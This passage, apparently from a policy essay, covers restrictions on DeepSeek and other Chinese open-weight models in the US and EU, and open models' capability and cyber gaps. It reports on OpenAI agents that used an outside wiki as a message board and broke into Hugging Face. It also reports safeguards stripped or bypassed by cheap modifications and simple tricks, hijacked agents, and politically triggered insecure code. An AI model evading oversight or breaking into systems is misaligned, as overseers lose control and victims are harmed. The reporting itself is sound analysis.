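Mullin's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own service. The company's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the state wide access to company data, and the app collects personal information and may track its users. The order also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. Johnson points out that some of these privacy concerns would apply to American models too. The order's only stated concern about the weights is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".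 Its evidence is therefore strongest for the hosted app, but the order also covers products that may never contact DeepSeek.

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". The order has no provision for readmitting DeepSeek's products if they pass a test, so the company has little to negotiate about.

### Why weights are harder to block than an app

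Keeping the hosted app off a government network is simple. The app has a known name in the app stores and sends every prompt to DeepSeek's servers, so administrators can stop employees from installing it and block traffic to those servers. If DeepSeek changes a server's address, they can block the new one.

Downloaded weights lose these identifying marks one after another:

1. Someone copies the files from a public website. After that, the model runs without contacting DeepSeek, so there is no traffic to block.
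2. A company installs the model on American servers. Its users connect to an American address, and its bills come from an American cloud provider.
3. The company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on its own data. Security software can recognize an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents, but even a small change to the weights produces a different hash.
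4. The company renames the model and puts it in a product. Other companies may build on that product without knowing what is inside.

In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions that the Chinese government censors.

Tracing is still possible in some cases. An investigator who has a model's files can compare them with the original, because fine-tuning usually keeps the network's structure and changes most weights only slightly. An investigator who can see only the model's answers can look for similarities in style, which is how the SCOUT method matched 12 models to R1. Both approaches require someone to suspect a particular product first. An agency with hundreds of software suppliers has to rely mainly on what those suppliers disclose. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen,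 2026) called third-party products a major tracking challenge.

### Whether an American-hosted copy is safe

Critics of broad bans argue that the main complaint against DeepSeek no longer applies when an American company runs the model. Weights are only numbers and can't connect to Beijing, and anyone can inspect the code that comes with them. If the server is in Virginia and an American company controls it, prompts stay there unless that company sends them elsewhere. Even the House committees accept most of this. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports them as saying that a Chinese model hosted on American soil is much less likely to pass users' data directly to China.

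The reply is that training also shapes what a model does, and a copy behaves the same way wherever it runs. CAISI got its results on hijacking and political narratives by running the weights on American servers. A hijacked agent could still leak an agency's data to its attacker, though not necessarily to China.

The House committees also cited researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive topic. The security company CrowdStrike reported this effect in R1 in November 2025. About 19% of the programs R1 wrote had serious vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned no sensitive topic, and about 27% did when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike had run the weights itself, so DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended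 the effect. Training a model to avoid certain subjects may have inadvertently affected the code it writes.

This is the best argument for extending restrictions to the weights, because a buyer who tests a model on ordinary prompts would miss the problem. The argument also applies to models from outside China, since any developer's training can have side effects that nobody has noticed. A 19% rate of serious flaws is already a reason to check the code, and a company can reduce the risks by testing the model on its own tasks, adding filters and limiting what an agent may do. Data protection justifies blocking the hosted app, but a ban on American-hosted copies needs evidence about how the model behaves, and the DHS order contains very little.

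### The House report on American companies

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP published their joint report on 20 November 2026. The investigation had begun in April and also covered the models' origins and training, as the Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains. It looked closely at three companies:

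- Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a model from China's Moonshot AI. The public found out only when an independent developer identified it.

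Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid or signed a contract with any Chinese developer, so a regulator looking for payments to China would have found none. The committees also reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading website for open models over the previous year. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a downloaded model may serve millions of customers or never run.

The chairmen compared the situation to Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese companies whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. They thought AI would be worse, because a technician can find a radio on a tower but not a renamed model inside another product. They have a good case that models are hard to trace, and Composer 2 is an example. Their evidence that companies depend on Chinese models is more mixed. DoorDash estimated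 that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes the report's 12 recommendations. They would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and have the government evaluate the models systematically. An "AI bill of materials" would list the models inside a product. This would directly address the tracing problem, but only if each supplier knows and discloses which models it used.

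The chairmen also want an American programme to build open-weight models, because the best American one ranked tenth in a recent comparison, behind six Chinese models. In September, Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A good American alternative might matter more to a company like Airbnb than a warning about Chinese models.

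Restrictions on buyers don't stop people who want to use a model for attacks. The House Homeland Security Committee's report describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in autumn 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The report also discusses the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. That model can build complete cyberattack programs by itself. It originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, but only 3% to 6% after modifications that cost an estimated $4,400. Zhipu published the weights even though it was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology.

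## How European regulators responded, and whether the EU AI Act reaches DeepSeek

European regulators first used data protection law against DeepSeek. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was already in force, and it applies to companies outside the EU that offer a service to people inside it. The AI Act also covers foreign companies, but its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

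### Italy's order and DeepSeek's reply

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with personal data and whether it stored that data in China. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the company had 20 days to answer. DeepSeek's two Chinese operating companies replied within two days, saying that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. In *Intelligenza artificiale*, a statement of 30 January, the authority called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025). It ordered the companies to limit their processing of Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

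According to the German blog datenschutz notizen, the authority rejected DeepSeek's argument because people in Italy were using its website, which was enough for the GDPR to apply even though the app was not available in Italian app stores. The authority also found that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate and had published its privacy policy only in English. The order settled the authority's legal position, but its effect depended on DeepSeek, which denied being subject to it. It is unclear whether the investigation has ended.

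DeepSeek was more cooperative with a second Italian regulator, the competition authority, which also enforces consumer law. In June 2025 that authority began investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Until then, according to the advertising lawyers' network GALA, DeepSeek had shown users only a generic notice that they were dealing with an AI system. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported in January that the case had ended with binding commitments. According to the Italian Competition Authority (2026), DeepSeek agreed to display permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and to invest in reducing hallucinations. The authority closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law.

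Within a year, the companies that had denied operating in Italy accepted binding terms from an Italian regulator. But a warning label is easy to add, while resolving the data protection authority's objections could require DeepSeek to change how it runs the whole service.

Forrester's *Oops! It Did It Again* reported early on that the Dutch and Irish privacy regulators were making inquiries too. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office normally leads such cases. DeepSeek has no EU office, so each national regulator has to pursue it separately.

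### Berlin's request to Apple and Google

Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, made the most persistent attempt. On 6 May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to make its data transfers to China lawful, stop them, or remove its apps from the German app stores, but DeepSeek refused.

The GDPR applied because DeepSeek offered the app in German, with a German description. A company may send personal data outside the EU only if the EU has recognised the other country's protection as adequate or the company provides equivalent safeguards. The EU has not recognised China's protection as adequate, and DeepSeek could not convince Kamp that it had equivalent safeguards. In particular, users have no enforceable rights in China against the state's access to their data.

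Kamp could have fined DeepSeek but decided against it because she could not have collected the money in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025). On 27 June she instead reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google, which, unlike DeepSeek, have European subsidiaries. She used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets anyone report illegal content to a platform (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany*, 2025). Apple and Google had to review the notice promptly but could decide for themselves whether to act on it.

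Google said it did not intend to remove the app, according to Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025). The commissioner's annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2025* of the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, confirms that both companies refused. At the end of 2025, her office was preparing a complaint through the platforms' own appeals procedure. The complaint could then go to an out-of-court settlement body.

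Critics have also objected to the method. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asked whether app stores should judge complex data protection disputes, and warned that an app could become illegal in one member state but remain legal in another. The concern is fair, but Kamp had few alternatives. A regulator that cannot reach a company has to work through intermediaries it can reach, and it has little power over them if they are free to reject its notice.

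Even a complete victory would have affected only the hosted service, not copies of R1 on German servers. According to the same annual report, removing someone's personal data from a published model may require deleting the model and every copy, or retraining it.

### What the AI Act requires for R1

The AI Act covers models as well as services. It applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Supplying a model free of charge counts, and the Act's recitals mention direct downloads and APIs as ways to place a model on the market. DeepSeek offered R1 through both. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model that generates text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and R1 took about 30 times that. DeepSeek's argument that it does not operate in Italy would therefore be a weak defence under the Act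 too.

A provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties:

1. Keep technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request.
2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

The first two do not apply to a model with a free and open licence if its weights, architecture and information on its use are public, unless the model poses systemic risk. R1 appears to qualify for this exemption. The exemption is not meant for models that a provider monetises, and DeepSeek sells access to R1 through an API. But anyone can run R1 without paying DeepSeek, so the API probably does not disqualify it.

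The two remaining duties concern training data, the subject on which DeepSeek has disclosed least. In its template for the summary, the Commission asks which other models generated any synthetic data. A truthful answer from DeepSeek would help settle the dispute over whether it trained on OpenAI's outputs.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it to keep the documentation and deal with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Open-weight models are exempt from this rule too, unless they pose systemic risk.

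DeepSeek does not have to meet these duties for R1 yet, because the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. By then R1 will be two and a half years old, and few people may still be using it. The delay does not cover V4, which DeepSeek released in 2026. If V4 meets the conditions for open models, DeepSeek has had to provide a copyright policy and a training summary for it since its release.

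### Could the Commission designate R1?

The Act's stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which it presumes at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. R1 used about a third of that. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators add back the compute that distillation saves, up to a factor of ten. The full factor would put R1 at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. The adjustment would apply only if the Commission could show that DeepSeek had relied heavily on another model to train R1, and the evidence for that is weak.

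The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act's criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, and how many businesses and people in the EU use the model. R1 would have been a reasonable candidate because of its size, benchmark results and popularity. The Italian data protection authority noted that millions of people had downloaded the service within days.

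Designation would change DeepSeek's legal position considerably:

| Duty | R1 as an ordinary open-weight model | R1 after designation |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for companies building on it | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Required | Required |
| EU representative | Exempt | Required |
| Model evaluation, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour | Not required | Required |
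| Reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, securing the model | Not required | Required |
| Deadline | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |

The Commission can designate a model that an efficient developer trained with too little compute to reach the threshold, but like any capability test, this works only after the release. By the time the Commission had built a case against R1, the weights would have been on thousands of computers. If an evaluation had then found problems, DeepSeek could have published a safer version, but nobody would have had to switch to it.

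The duty to secure a model is meant to prevent theft of its weights, so it also makes little sense for DeepSeek, which releases its weights for free.

### Who signed the code of practice

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for models with systemic risk. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways.

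Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the position in early 2026:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha, Mistral AI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
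| Declined | Meta |
| Had not signed | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

No major Chinese developer had signed the code by then, though the Act binds developers whether or not they sign. Meta also refused to sign, so the split is not simply between China and the West. The Commission can still fine Meta because the company has offices, customers and assets in the EU. It depends far more on voluntary cooperation from DeepSeek, which has not offered any through the code.

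### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets them out by article:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
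| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine a provider for giving false or incomplete answers, or for refusing access to a model. For a provider with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less than that. Before using Article 93, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments.

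The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have prepared their documents, appointed a representative and either signed the code or complied in another way.

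According to Cornelißen, more than 30 providers received requests, and most had not already been talking informally with the AI Office. DeepSeek could well fit that description, but the Commission has not named the recipients. If DeepSeek did receive a request, its answer would be the first direct test of whether it accepts the AI Act.

In September, the Commission's spokesperson, Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Regnier was answering questions about OpenAI, whose agents had used an outside wiki as a message board. Even in that case, the Commission relied on what the developer told it, and OpenAI had filed an incident report. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes a complaint by Brando Benifei that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into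 the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Benifei was one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act.

The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other developers' models. Its capacity is still small. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in October of the pace of enforcement and its resources.

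### What the EU can do when it cannot reach the developer

The EU could fine DeepSeek but has no obvious way to collect the money, which is the problem Kamp identified in Berlin. A representative would give the AI Office a contact address but no assets from which to collect the fine. The threat of losing the European market is also weaker for DeepSeek than for OpenAI or Google, because DeepSeek earns nothing when a European company downloads its weights.

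The Commission has more influence over the hosted service. It could order DeepSeek to withdraw the app and the API from the EU, then press app stores and internet providers to help if the company refused. The Italian consumer case suggests that DeepSeek will make small changes to keep European users, but the Berlin case suggests that it will refuse major ones and that platforms may not help unless a law or a court requires it.

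Recalling the weights would achieve much less. DeepSeek could delete its official files, and the Commission could ask websites in Europe to remove their copies, but copies already downloaded would keep working and websites outside the EU would still offer the files.

The EU could instead place duties on the businesses that use R1, but its current rules give them few of a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, that threshold is about 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek used far less to turn V3 into R1, so a European company could do the same without becoming a provider. The resulting model could reason much better than V3, and nobody within the EU's reach would have to evaluate it as a general-purpose model.

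The guidelines make one exception. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where people may use its model, a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. R1's licence contains no such exclusion, so DeepSeek formally remains the responsible party, although it is the one the EU has the least power over.

The Act regulates European businesses according to how they use a model. A European company that uses R1 to screen job applicants, for example, will have to meet the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed until December 2027. The EU can enforce these rules because the company is in Europe. The rules protect people from careless or unfair uses by businesses but, like the American rules for buyers, do little to stop attackers.

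The AI Office could also test R1 without DeepSeek's permission, as CAISI did in the United States, and publish warnings for European users. That may be its most practical option, though it would not give the office control over DeepSeek.

### R1 as an industrial opportunity

Some European economists considered R1 good news. *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argued that cheaper models gave EU companies a chance to catch up by building small models and applications on top of large ones that others had paid for. It also argued that investing in large models had become riskier, because developers were copying each other's abilities and competing harder on price.

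Bruegel pointed to an experiment in which researchers taught a model to reason using only 1,000 worked examples and about seven hours of training. It expected lower prices to attract so many users that demand for computing would still grow, so Europe would need more data centres even if it stopped trying to build the largest models.

The brief gets some details of R1 wrong. It names OpenAI's o1 as a probable source of the training examples, which DeepSeek denies. It also mistakes the cost of V3 for the cost of fine-tuning and treats R1 as a small model. Its main argument still holds, because the distilled versions of R1 were small and cheap.

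Bruegel also saw a dilemma for policymakers. If developers can freely learn from each other's models, users get better and cheaper AI, but companies have less reason to pay for the original training. A European strategy of building on others' models depends on someone continuing to pay for that training and publish the results.

This gives the EU a reason to be cautious about enforcement. If it drove DeepSeek's models out of Europe, the European companies that Bruegel wanted to help would be among the first hurt. But a European industry that depends on such models would also depend on developers who can ignore the AI Office and might stop publishing their weights at any time.

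## How many developers followed, and how far behind the leaders they are

By December 2026, at least five Chinese companies besides DeepSeek had published the weights of strong models, as had several American companies. On one commonly used index, the best of these models was about three months behind the best closed one. The three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were still American and still kept their best models closed.

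### Open-weight releases after R1

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimates training compute where it can. These are its figures for some of the main open-weight models up to April 2026, with OpenAI's closed GPT-5 for comparison:

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, updated version | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
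| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 145.8 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 140.8 | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 145.6 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 144.6 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.6 | No estimate |
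| GPT-5 (closed) | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 |

Every open model with a compute estimate used roughly half the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Five developers built strong models below that threshold, so V3 was not an exception. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the compute, although Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. Alibaba's larger Qwen3-Max probably crossed the threshold, but Alibaba sold it only through an API.

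The newer models were also better at practical work. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking fixed 56.2% of a set of faults in real software, compared with 25.4% for the original R1 and 63.0% for GPT-5. DeepSeek had reported 49.2% for R1 on the same benchmark, so these scores depend a lot on the testing setup. K2 Thinking attracted less attention than R1, with a tenth as many downloads from the main website for open models a month after release.

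That changed in the summer of 2026, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that these two models could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, whereas nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. Their claim about R1 is an exaggeration.

No company has stayed ahead of the other open developers. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored highest of any open model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis until Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it in July. Brand and Lambert reported that by 20 October the leader was a model from Xiaomi, a company best known for its phones. Moonshot retook the lead in November with Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek released V4 in the spring and the smaller V4.1 Flash in the autumn, but by then it was one of several strong Chinese developers.

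American companies published weights too. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. In October 2026 Nvidia updated its Nemotron family and the start-up Reflection released Beam 1.0, which Brand and Lambert considered the strongest American model under a permissive licence. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

Adding the closed developers gives about fifteen companies at or fairly near the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI; DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Tencent; and Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection. Which companies are close enough to count is a matter of judgment, but fifteen is well within the "tens of organizations" that Sastry and colleagues counted in 2024. A regulator could keep a list of them, though about half would be Chinese.

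### The gap in general ability

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten an open model's score and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
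|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI announced the first version of o1 in mid-September 2024. Llama 3.1, an older model, had been closer to the leaders of its day, so R1's gap was not a record low. R1 stood out because it could reason and was cheap.

The gap also grows by a day every day until someone publishes better weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap is therefore smallest on the day of release, and an average over time is more useful. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave an average of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI's average for January to May 2026 was four months.

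CAISI found longer gaps. In the spring, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In its next assessment, it judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a gap of six months (CAISI, 2026).

The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, and the benchmark's questions can end up in the training data. Epoch AI saw something similar when it gave models 11 tasks from its own office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that closed models did best on well-defined jobs such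 as coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with those.

The followers are about three or four months behind the leaders on the popular indexes, and probably six months or more behind on work that developers could not prepare for. The difference in ability can grow even if the lag stays the same, because the leaders improve more in four months when progress speeds up.

### The gap in cyber skills

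The gap has mattered most in hacking, where a few months can decide whether defenders fix a flaw before attackers find it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability in a program, and simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. One network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

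| Evaluator | Open model | Closed model of similar skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests in 2025 | Releases from January to September 2025 | Various | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) on short tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (August) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months |

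The last two results are closer than they seem. Epoch's gap of six to seven months runs from the spring to October, when Epoch published its comparison. At the end of August, when Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.3's weights, the gap was four to six months.

AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Open models did not repeat it at first. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together that month, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average on the 32-step network, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators also gave it 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3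 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41.

GLM-5.3 arrived a month later. Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety because it considered the model so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier, and that simple tricks still got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI published its own assessment of the model that month, and an independent test by Epoch AI supports the finding about exploits. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had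 not yet reached users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

Moonshot tried a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new and better-protected networks, though neither could complete the hardest one. The weights came out in November, so the gap was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July while the skills of downloadable models had increased.

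In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP went further, writing that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. They are right that six months is not a safe minimum, but it is still within the range of lags that evaluators measure. The larger change is in what the followers' models can do. A model five months behind the 2026 frontier can break into a weakly defended company network, while its 2025 counterpart was mediocre at hacking.

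AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt on one of its networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the three.

### How investors reacted to Kimi K3

Investors treated the arrival of another Chinese rival differently the second time. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared share prices around the two releases:

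| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell by the same amount after both releases, but R1 hurt companies that sell chips, and K3 hurt other Chinese developers. Taboga's explanation is that R1 suggested frontier AI might need far fewer chips, while K3 came with no such claim. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half of OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times Zhipu's price for GLM-5.2. K3 also generated about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running all of Artificial Analysis's tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 with GLM-5.2. The news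 was therefore that buyers had another supplier of near-frontier AI, at close to a frontier price.

Taboga rightly treats this comparison as descriptive. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating. But general market anxiety does not easily explain why Zhipu lost a third of its value in three days while Alibaba and Tencent barely moved.

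Zhipu and MiniMax earn most of their money from their models, whereas Alibaba and Tencent have other large businesses to fall back on. If each new open release can wipe out much of a smaller rival's value, some of the fifteen companies may not be able to pay for their next model. Moonshot, by contrast, had to stop taking new subscribers for a while because it could not serve everyone who wanted K3.

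### How many large models to expect

In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* how many models would cross the legal thresholds for training compute. They gave a 90% chance that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and the same chance that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. But they expected only 14 to 16 new models a year to use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

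Their method has four steps:

1. They projected the world's total computing for AI. One analysis had it growing 3.4-fold a year, and past training runs suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the first number three times the weight of the second, so the growth rate was (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4, or about 4.1.
2. They assigned 40% of this computing to training models that developers release, falling to 30% from 2027. The rest goes to experiments and to running finished models.
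3. They estimated how much of each year's training compute the largest single run would take. In most earlier years it had been between 10% and 50%.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large received eight to thirteen times as much compute in total. Dividing each share by the size of the models gives their number.

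As training compute grows, more models pass a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, but the number within a factor of ten of the largest model stays flat. In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, which took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. All models within a factor of ten of it took 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP together, enough for two models of Gemini Ultra's size or 24 a tenth as large. If every compute budget then grows fourfold, so does the largest run, and there is still room for between two and 24 models within a factor of ten of it.

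It is too early to judge the forecast, but it looks plausible so far. About 20 known models were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and about 30 by April 2025. Even if that pace never increased, the total would reach about 140 by the end of 2028. Hardware growth is also on track. The 3.4-fold estimate assumed that the stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that new capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A direct count for late 2026 is harder because developers disclose less. Epoch AI's table has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6.

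These are counts of models, and one developer can release many. OpenAI released GPT-5 and five numbered successors, up to GPT-5.5, in under nine months. If each company near the top released two large models a year, 15 models would come from seven or eight companies. A hundred or more models above 10^25 FLOP could therefore come from a few dozen developers or fewer, and the regulator's paperwork would grow much faster than the number of developers it oversees.

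The count also misses developers. It would include none of the open models with a compute estimate in the first table, although a regulator worried about what people can download would want to know about all of them. A threshold that moves with the largest run has the same problem. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025, so a threshold at a tenth of that would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost nine times the compute of Kimi K2.5.

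### Whether a few companies can keep the lead

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, argued soon after R1 appeared that nobody would monopolise this technology. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, he wrote that a developer needs only scale, meaning computing power and data worth millions to billions of dollars, and skill, meaning dozens to hundreds of very good researchers. He saw no secret ingredient that the United States could protect. Each time OpenAI had reached a new level, other companies matched it within a few years at most and usually within months. They also spent less, because they could use research published in the meantime.

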